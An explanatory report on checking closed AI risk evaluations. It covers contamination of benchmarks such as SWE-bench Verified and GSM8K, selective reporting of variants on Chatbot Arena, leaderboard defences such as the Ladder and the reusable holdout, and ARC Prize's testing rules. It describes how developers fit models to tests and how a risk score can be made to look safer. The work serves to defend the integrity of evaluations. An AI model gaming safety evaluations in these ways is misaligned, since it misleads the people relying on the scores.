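# Validating closed AI risk evaluations without publishing their test sets

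## What a closed evaluation is and what has to be checked

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The evaluation is closed when its owner does not publish the questions, the answers or the evidence behind the result. Companies and governments use closed evaluations to judge whether a model is dangerous, for instance whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Secrecy makes a test harder to cheat on, but it also leaves outsiders with few ways to check whether the score is right.

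### How a model gets a score

An evaluator starts with a test set of questions or tasks, each with a correct answer or a rule for grading. The evaluator gives every item to the model, grades the responses and combines the grades into one number, such as the percentage correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. GSM8K is used to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and a response is graded on whether its final answer exactly matches the key. Long answers have no single key, so evaluators write a grading guide and often have a second language model apply it. In *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to compare these automatic graders with human graders on a sample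 of responses.

The score is informative only if the model has not already learned the answers. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) gives the example of a system that marks tumours on brain scans. A flexible enough system can memorise the scans it trained on, so it will score perfectly on those patients but may fail on the next one. Researchers call this over-fitting, and they guard against it with a held-out set, which consists of test items that the evaluator keeps from the developer so that the developer cannot fit the model to them. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of web text that includes published tests.

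Gal, who has run several public competitions, notes that entrants can over-fit to a hidden test set just by learning whether each new version did better than the last. Organisers therefore often keep one hidden set for the running leaderboard and another for the final result. Evaluators can also over-fit when they adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, that evaluators tune on 70–80% of the items and report results only on the remaining 20–30%, which they should not look at while tuning.

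### What a risk evaluation decides

Developers and governments use risk evaluations to decide whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it. The results often go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that many safety cases assume a model probably cannot cause harm with a dangerous ability it did not show in testing. They think this assumption is weak. Testing can prove that a model is able to do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. When other researchers built better tools around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

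A developer wants a high score on a leaderboard but a low score on a risk evaluation, and access to the test helps with both. Gal imagines a contest for the safest cooking assistant in which the organiser publishes the safety questions. Every entrant makes sure its assistant handles those questions, so every assistant scores zero risk, and nobody learns how any of them would answer a different question. He also gives the real example of Volkswagen, whose cars switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory tests but emitted nitrogen oxides at about 40 times the US limit on the road.

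### Why owners close a test, and to whom

Owners usually give contamination as the reason for keeping their test sets private. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a suspicious case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming site and none of ten recent ones.

Some test items are also dangerous in themselves. A set of hard questions about growing a virus, with expert answers, partly serves as instructions for growing one. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misuse test is reassuring only if the testers are better than real attackers at drawing out a model's harmful abilities, which may require keeping some of the testers' models and tools from attackers.

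Test sets are also kept private to protect property, since expert questions are expensive to write and some companies sell evaluation as a service. Scale AI, for example, runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also supplies training data to developers. Truong and colleagues see a conflict of interest here, because the training data that clients buy may resemble the tasks on the test.

Calling a test closed leaves open who cannot see it. The common arrangements differ a good deal:

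| Arrangement | What the public sees | What the developer sees | What an outside evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests its own model | A summary, if the developer publishes one | Everything | Whatever the developer shares |
| An evaluator sends private questions to the developer's servers | Scores | Scores, and the questions if it logs them | The questions, answers and responses |
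| An evaluator runs the developer's model on its own machines | Scores | Scores | The questions, answers, responses and model |
| A protected system hides the model and the test from each other's owners | Scores | Its own model and the score | Its own test and the score |

The best arrangement depends on whom the parties are willing to trust, and *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes several variants of private testing on that basis. A government body can run the evaluation itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face-recognition software on images that it keeps from the vendors, and it publishes the error rates. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has now launched a programme on the same principle for AI models, beginning with models that handle both images and text.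 A regulator that only receives a developer's report is in a much weaker position, because it learns only what the developer chose to include unless the law entitles it to more.

### The four claims behind a score

Anyone who relies on a closed evaluation accepts four claims, and good evidence for one of them does little for the others.

1. The evaluator ran the test as described, on the model in question. Example: the company tested the same version that it later released.
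2. The items and answers are correct. Example: the key to a chemistry question names the right compound.
3. The test measures what its owner says it measures. Example: a model cannot pass a test of "reasoning" by recalling facts.
4. The scores predict something outside the test. Example: novices do better in a real laboratory with the help of a model that scored high on biology questions than with one that scored low.

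A checker mainly needs records to confirm how a test was run. The International Network's guide recommends that evaluators keep full logs of inputs and outputs and record the model version, provider, settings and test code version. The provider matters because two companies can serve nominally the same model with different abilities, for instance when one compresses it to save computing power. In a risk evaluation, testing a degraded copy would make the released model look safer than it is.

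Secrecy hampers checks on the test items most, because the obvious way to find a wrong answer in the answer key is to read the questions. Only people given access by the owner can find such errors in a closed test, whereas anyone can report them in a public one.

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what its owner says it measures. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, cites GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in three subjects. Developers have presented high scores on it as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, though in Reuel's view the questions do not test reasoning. Such gaps are common. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Even that count is generous, because it includes benchmarks whose creators merely suggested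 that their design came closer to what users want. When articles defined the ability under test, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that most AI benchmarks are public. Secrecy therefore cannot be the main cause of the problem, and publishing the questions would not fix it.

Bean and colleagues treat prediction as one aspect of construct validity, but this section separates the two because a checker needs different material for each. Predictive skill is how much better the scores forecast later outcomes than a simple reference forecast does. A researcher can measure it from the scores and outcomes without seeing the questions. Barnett and Thiergart explain why predictive skill should not be assumed. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer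 about 60% of further questions from the same set, but real attacks do not come from that set.

### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues propose that the owner of a benchmark keep its content private but publish its design, so that outsiders can still examine much of the test. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether a response matches the key, and the procedure for turning item scores into a total. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure, along with the evidence that the scores reflect it. None of the tests they examine does this perfectly. Stanford's HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, publishes nearly everything, which risks contamination. Scale AI keeps its SEAL questions secret but discloses only a broad outline of what they cover.

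Truong and colleagues base their argument for private content on economic models of incentives. A developer who knows a benchmark's exact questions and scoring may find that the easiest way to raise a model's score is to fit the model to those questions. If the evaluator draws new hidden questions each time, the score becomes random from the developer's point of view, and preparing for any one question gains little. Truong and colleagues cite a proof by Braverman and Garg that some randomness is necessary for the best result, meaning the most accurate classification after subtracting the effort candidates put into changing themselves to suit the test.

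Other work they cite is less favourable to secrecy. When a hidden test never changes, developers can pool their scores to infer what is in it, which gives them an advantage over developers who work alone. Hiding a scoring rule can also make it less accurate if its designer does not know what the candidates believe about it. These models mostly concern people who adjust themselves to a classifier, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy and do not prove that private tests work.

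Publishing a test's design lets outsiders dispute what the test is for and why its owner believes that it works. But the proposal is unclear about scoring. Truong and colleagues class the scoring rule as content, which the owner should hide, but elsewhere list scoring methods among the things the owner should disclose. This matters in a risk evaluation because readers cannot tell what a pass means unless they know which scores count as dangerous. A published design also helps outsiders judge only two of the four claims: construct validity and, if they can get data on outcomes, prediction. It does not let them find wrong answers in the key or confirm which model the evaluator tested.

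### The SAT as a precedent

Truong and colleagues model this arrangement on the SAT, the College Board's US college-admission exam. The College Board keeps the live questions secret but publishes the exam's specifications. Its *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite* (2022) is more than 170 pages long and sets out what each section measures, how many questions come from each area and how much time students have, with sample questions. The College Board checks the secret questions itself. Subject experts review them, and large, representative samples of test takers try them out, according to its *Research and Test Development*. The public has to take the results of these checks largely on trust.

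Prediction is easier to examine. *SAT Score Relationships with College GPA* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2024) compared the SAT scores of 111,899 students at 70 institutions with their college grades. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, SAT scores had a correlation of 0.53 with first-year grades. High-school grades had a correlation of 0.57, and the two together reached 0.63. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in college grades accounted for, so adding the SAT to high-school grades raises that share from about 32% to about 40%. Colleges mostly admit students with higher scores, and this narrower range weakens the correlation seen among enrolled students, so the figures are statistically corrected to estimate the correlation among SAT takers in general.

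The College Board produced that study about its own exam, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can run the same kind of check. The Overdeck Family Foundation describes a project led by Michele Tine of Dartmouth College, in which researchers used records from several highly selective colleges to relate scores on the SAT and the ACT, a rival exam, to first-year grades. They did not need to see the questions because the colleges already had the scores and grades. AI risk evaluations have no comparable store of outcomes, and nobody wants to wait for attacks to find out whether a test predicted them.

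Even SAT questions have leaked. Hundreds that the College Board had not yet used were exposed in a breach, according to THE Journal's *Massive Breach Exposes Hundreds of Questions for Future SAT Exams* (2016). The College Board later moved the exam to computers and gave each student a different but comparable set of questions, partly to make leaks less useful. Websites in China are still selling questions, according to a January 2026 New York Times report quoted in Currier's *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* (2026).

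Truong and colleagues argue that AI tests are even more exposed than student exams. A student remembers only some of the questions and is unlikely to spread them widely, but a model on a developer's servers has to receive the full text of every question. The developer can log that text, so a single complete run may give it the whole set. The evaluator can keep the answer key, but a developer that has the questions can pay experts to answer them. Scale AI tries to limit the damage by excluding models that may already have been exposed to its questions. Truong and colleagues recommend that test owners also replace hidden questions regularly or generate new ones. Someone then has to check each new batch for errors and establish that its scores are comparable with the old ones.

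## How developers fit models to SWE-bench Verified and Chatbot Arena

A test's owner loses some public trust by keeping it private, so it matters how much developers can raise their scores when they can see the test or probe it repeatedly. For example, some solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, ended up in the training data of leading models. Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to leak, but developers could still raise their scores by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

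### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem pairs a report of a bug or missing feature with the change a programmer made to resolve it. The model receives the report and the old code and writes its own fix. The evaluator then runs automated tests that the model has not seen, and the fix passes only if every test succeeds. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems, with three reviewers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers began routinely reporting scores on it when they released a model.

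OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company abandoned the benchmark that February because many of the automated tests reject correct fixes and models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They judged 82 (59.4%) so flawed that even the best model or programmer would find them extremely hard or impossible. In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem did not specify. For example, one test loads a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One problem's tests covered three bugs in a mathematics library, only one of which was described. The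 remaining seven had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems still make up 16% of the 500, and three experts had approved each of them in 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The automated tests also err in the other direction, by passing fixes that should fail. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, on problems from three of the 12 projects (95 of the 500 problems), and would have rejected many of them.

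OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that it had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them need a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given hints, OpenAI used a further model to check the strongest cases for this.

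These results show that the models had seen parts of the benchmark, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. As of 1 September 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard was 97.0%, by Claude Opus 5, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because so many score near the maximum. A model that scores 97% on all 500 problems fails only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged extremely hard or impossible. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the model remembered or guessed what the tests required, or whether the engineers overestimated the difficulty.

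OpenAI now reports results on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of programming problems. The company found contamination there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### How much contamination adds to a score

Most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers therefore have to estimate its effect from outside.

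Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately contaminated small language models with MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test into ordinary web text and trained models from scratch on each mixture. The models had from 34 million to 344 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. With up to 10 copies, the models solved almost none of the problems, about the same as uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near 100%. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, judging by how well they predicted the text of the test.

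The contaminated models had memorised the answers without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to the level of the uncontaminated models. Making the models choose their words more randomly also exposed the difference, cutting scores by a factor of about two at low contamination and up to 40 at high contamination. An evaluator who controls this randomness could treat a large drop in scores as a warning sign without seeing the training data.

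One hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion that the largest model was trained on. Accidental contamination probably makes up a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on more fresh text weakens the effect. But commercial models are also far larger, which strengthens it. The experiment therefore shows how contamination behaves, but not how many copies would distort a leading model's score.

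The same researchers also found an error unrelated to contamination. A widely used scoring program scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70%. The researchers were able to work with the program's developers to correct the error because the code and the answers were both public.

A researcher can look for signs that a model someone else trained has seen a test by checking what the model predicts. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, examined 31 open models with two public mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. They gave each model the opening of a problem and checked whether it predicted the next five tokens exactly. A capable model can sometimes do this without having seen the problem, so they repeated the check on reworded versions. A large fall in accuracy on the reworded text suggests that the model has memorised the original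 wording. In their worked example, a model gets 38.47% of the continuations right on the original text and 21.52% on the reworded text, a relative fall of 44%.

GSM8K and MATH each come with a separate set of practice problems, which developers are allowed to train on. About half of the 31 models showed signs of having been trained on them, often without their developers disclosing it. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued every sampled passage in 223 of GSM8K's practice problems and 67 of MATH's. It did the same for 25 of MATH's test problems, which developers should not train on.

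Xu and colleagues compare the fall on the practice problems with the fall on the test problems, so their method can't distinguish a model that trained equally on both sets from one that trained on neither. No other detection method covers every case, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against treating "no contamination detected" as proof that the training data were clean. Detecting contamination also doesn't show how much it inflated a model's score. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that models still get some leaked questions wrong.

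The most direct measurement comes from writing a new version of the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 2,108 new problems without help from AI. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out the problem if the two answers differed. After further checks they kept 1,205 problems, chosen so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, and named the new set GSM1k.

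A lower score on GSM1k is evidence of contamination only if its problems are no harder than those in GSM8K, so the researchers also tested that. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and paid them for spotting the odd one out. People succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes and 4.07 from GSM8K, so the new test may have been slightly easier.

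The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8K. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models could solve problems they hadn't seen. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops, though the link was loose.

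Scores on a contaminated test can therefore be nearly right if the test is easy for the model, because a model gains nothing from remembering the answer to a problem it can solve anyway. Remembering answers helps most on problems the model couldn't otherwise solve, such as the SWE-bench problems whose tests require a name that nobody could work out from the description. Risk evaluations often concern abilities at the edge of what models can do, so the small drops in the leading models' scores on school arithmetic offer little reassurance about contamination in those evaluations.

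Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. To test companies' models, they had to send the questions to the companies' servers, so they also held back a few extra problems in case those questions leaked. Delaying publication this way keeps a test out of training data for a while and still lets outsiders check the answers later.

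A model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that this inflates scores even when the benchmark was absent from the training data. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes each project's later history because it contains the human fix.

### How developers selected scores on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The organisers, LMArena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports players. The method gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that model A beats model B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

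Visitors to Chatbot Arena keep writing new requests, so a developer cannot memorise the test in advance. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers still gained an unfair advantage. They analysed two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard.

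Singh and colleagues mainly object to private testing. A provider could enter unreleased models under false names, see how they scored, and publish only the one it preferred. They counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories.

To find out what a provider might gain from multiple entries, researchers entered the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

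LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. This does not answer the complaint, because a provider allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits from such chance differences.

The size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they describe its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends only on the spread between the simulated models, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. It says the gain fades as the public model collects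 new votes.

LMArena also denies any favouritism. It says it published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many models as capacity allowed. Under the rules as updated in May 2025, providers may still test many variants and receive the results privately. If a provider has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena labels the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

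The Llama 4 model that Meta entered on the public leaderboard was also customised to appeal to human voters, and Meta had not made this clear, according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. LMArena then added the version that Meta had released for download. Anyone who had assumed that the first score was for the downloadable version was misled.

Private testing also gives a company more data, because each variant receives requests from visitors. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. LMArena disputed their figure of 8.8% for open-source models, saying that open models made up 40.9%. The two sides differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from those that only have downloadable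 weights. Together, those two groups make up 38.6%.

Old requests are useful because some recur. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% recurred word for word in January. To test whether such data could raise a score, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on data mixtures that were 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors. An AI judge compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had not made the model more knowledgeable.

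LMArena replies that the experiment cannot support claims about Arena scores because it used a fixed set with an AI judge instead of the Arena itself. This is a fair objection about the size of the gain, but the experiment still shows that a developer can fit a model to the kind of question a test contains without having its exact questions.

### How much luck adds to the best of 27 scores

The effect of choosing among variants is easy to calculate for a test with right and wrong answers. Suppose a model would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and an evaluator gives it 400 of them, chosen at random. Its score will depend on which questions are drawn, and the typical size of this variation, the standard error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

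Now suppose a developer enters 27 variants that all have a true score of 70%, and that their errors are independent. The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will score about 74.6%, which is 4.6 points too high. In a risk evaluation, the developer would prefer the lowest score, which would be about 65.4%.

In practice the errors are seldom independent. If all 27 variants answer the same 400 questions, an easy set raises all their scores. Variants of one model also tend to fail on the same questions. The developer can exploit only the part of the error that differs between variants. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

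| Variants entered | Gain with independent errors | Gain with correlation 0.75 | Gain with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 3.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 27 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |

On Chatbot Arena, different visitors judge each variant on different requests, so errors in the variants' scores are probably closer to independent than on a fixed test. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. LMArena makes this point in its defence, saying that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. An evaluator can remove the part due to luck by retesting the chosen variant on new questions. In the example, its expected score would return to 70%.

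### How an evaluator can limit what scores reveal

A developer can learn much more from a hidden test by using each score to plan the next entry. For example, if a test has 400 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, a developer can submit 100 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scores below 50%, and then submit the majority answer to each question. This final entry will score about 65% on those 400 questions but only 50% on new ones.

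Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, limits how often people may submit and how precisely it reports their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a stricter rule in *The Ladder*. The organiser announces a new score only when an entry beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is one percentage point, the organiser can announce at most about 100 improvements, however many entries arrive. In the example above, most random entries would reveal only that they had failed to beat the best score by the margin.

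Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3), where k is the number of entries and n the number of test items. The error of Kaggle's method can grow in proportion to √k. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 would multiply Kaggle's worst-case error by 10 and the Ladder's bound by about 1.3. They also applied the Ladder to the entries from a real Kaggle competition, and the ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's own, so the protection made little difference to honest participants.

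The rule works less well against someone with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. By this bound, a company that entered 27 variants under 27 names would require a test about 27 times as large. The Ladder also guarantees only that the best score so far is accurate. A risk evaluator needs an accurate score for the model the developer is about to release, which may not be the one with the best score.

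The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a public test set alongside the secret one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, describes a version for AI models. The evaluator scores each model on both sets and adds random noise to the secret score. If the two scores are close, the developer receives only the public score, which it could have calculated itself. If they are far apart, the developer has probably fitted its model to the public questions, and the evaluator reports the noisy secret score. An honest developer therefore learns very little about the secret questions. With the chapter's example settings, it learns roughly 20 times more slowly than if the evaluator reported every secret score.

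Both methods protect individual questions but still let developers learn what kinds of questions are on the test. If a secret mathematics test always consists mostly of competition problems, developers will notice and train for them. Replacing the questions every month does not help if the new ones come from the same source.

### When secrecy helps and when openness does better

Economists have studied similar problems in workplaces, where employees can learn to exploit the measures used to reward them. Truong and colleagues apply a model by Ederer and colleagues to AI tests. If an evaluator combines scores for two abilities using public weights, a developer will concentrate on whichever ability raises the combined score most for the effort. If the evaluator instead announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, a cautious developer will work on both abilities. Ederer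 and colleagues show that this can produce better results than any scheme with public weights, but their argument requires that the developer dislike risk and know more than the evaluator about which ability is easier to improve.

Braverman and Garg proved the value of randomness, but they consider a secret scoring rule impractical because "some information is bound to leak over time". Drawing fresh hidden questions provides the randomness without a secret rule.

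Publishing a test works better when the easiest way to pass is to learn the skill it is meant to measure. A learner driver who knows that the examiner will ask for parallel parking practises it, which is what the examiner wants. Truong and colleagues accept that transparency can have the advantage when people respond to a published rule by improving instead of gaming it.

Stanford AIMS Lab expresses a related condition mathematically. The harm from gaming is at most proportional to the distance between what the developer expects the test to cover and what matters in real use. If the two coincide, a developer that knows exactly what kinds of question to expect still does best by building a model that performs well in real use. But the individual questions must stay hidden unless they cover every task that matters.

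When an evaluator tests models repeatedly, using more questions reduces the role of luck, but developers also learn more about the kind of test they face. Telling two models apart takes four times as many questions if the gap between them is half as large. The chapter recommends that evaluators keep adding kinds of tasks that the test has covered too little, for example after users report a failure that it missed. This makes what developers have learned about the test's old biases less useful to them.

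Tests of dangerous abilities are unlikely to meet the condition for openness, because their questions sample only a few of the ways a model could help someone do harm.

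## How the ARC Prize compares scores on public and hidden tasks

ARC-AGI is a series of tests in which an AI model must work out the rules of puzzles it has not seen before. In the first two versions, the model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, it plays short games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, publishes some of the tasks and hides the rest. It compares scores on the two sets to look for overfitting, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM8K and GSM1k. ARC-AGI tests reasoning rather than danger, but the owner of a secret risk evaluation could adopt most of the foundation's rules.

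### Public, semi-private and private tasks

Anyone can download the public tasks and train a model on them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks. It sends each task to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software use a model. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires every provider it tests to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, a promise not to keep the tasks. ARC Prize also leaves web search off, because a model that searched for help could leak the tasks to the web.

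Outsiders cannot check whether a provider keeps this promise. ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private. A secure enclave, a computing environment that the machine's operator cannot read, would replace the promise with a technical barrier.

The private tasks never pass through a commercial API. ARC Prize uses them for the final ranking in its yearly Kaggle competition, where entrants submit software that runs without internet access. The running leaderboard in the 2025 competition used the semi-private tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in each hidden set (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

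Outsiders can't look for mistakes in the hidden tasks, so ARC Prize has ordinary people try them. At least two people solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people try each game, and the game goes back to its designer unless at least two of them complete every level. A puzzle with a wrong answer would probably fail this check, since two people would have to make the same mistake independently for it to pass.

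### ARC Prize's rules for itself and for developers

AI companies help fund ARC Prize, the foundation that grades their models, and five of them became sponsors while it was developing ARC-AGI-3. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize names all its donors and gives them no access to the hidden tasks and no say in what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members must disclose any shares, advisory roles, or past or pending jobs at a company whose models ARC Prize tests, and must stay out of decisions about that company.

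Three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, review the policy and the testing methods. The panel had four members when ARC Prize announced it, and its task was to audit the verification process. ARC Prize now describes the panel's work as a high-level review that does not cover every result, so the panel might never see a mistake in one model's score.

ARC Prize publishes a public model's score within 30 days of finishing the test, and an unreleased model's score within 30 days of the model's release. This prevents a company from hiding a poor score for a model it sells. The deadline does not cover variants the company never releases, which leaves some room for the kind of selection developers practised on Chatbot Arena. ARC Prize tries to limit this by refusing to act as a development tool and warning providers not to expect repeated tests to guide their improvements,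 but its policy sets no maximum number of tests.

Another rule restricts the main leaderboard to commercial APIs that earn more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many paying customers has to build models that work well in general. This is only partly reassuring, because large companies also advertise their scores. Chollet and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results when releasing models in 2025.

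If ARC Prize suspects that a developer has targeted the hidden tasks, it investigates. It can then remove the results, announce the removal, and ban the developer, permanently if necessary.

ARC Prize does not follow all of its own rules. Its policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 12 runs, all of which cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. Overspending does not make a score wrong, but readers can spot it only because ARC Prize discloses what each run cost. A test owner should therefore publish records of its runs as well as its rules.

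### How large a gap ARC Prize allows

ARC Prize verifies selected open-source systems submitted by outside developers. The developer provides the code and reports a score on the public tasks. ARC Prize reviews the code and runs the system itself on the semi-private tasks. It accepts the new score if the gap between the two scores is within set numerical limits.

| Test | Which tasks ARC Prize considers harder | Largest accepted difference |
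|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither, the two sets are closely matched | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Public | 15 points |

The limits differ because the public and hidden tasks can differ in difficulty, so a system's scores on them can differ even if no one cheated. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, ARC Prize expects a somewhat higher score on the public tasks because they are easier.

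ARC Prize has contradicted itself about whether the public or private games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026, called the public games "materially easier" than the private ones, which in that paper include the semi-private games. The current policy states the reverse and does not explain the change. A system that scores 10 points higher on the public games would look normal by the April account but suspicious by the current one.

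The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 is very strict for a test of this size. If the public evaluation set has 120 tasks, like the semi-private one, and ARC Prize drew both at random from a large pool, then each score of a system that can solve half the pool has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The errors are independent, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 6.5 points. The two scores of a system with no unfair advantage on the public tasks would be within 3 points of each other only a little more than a third of the time.

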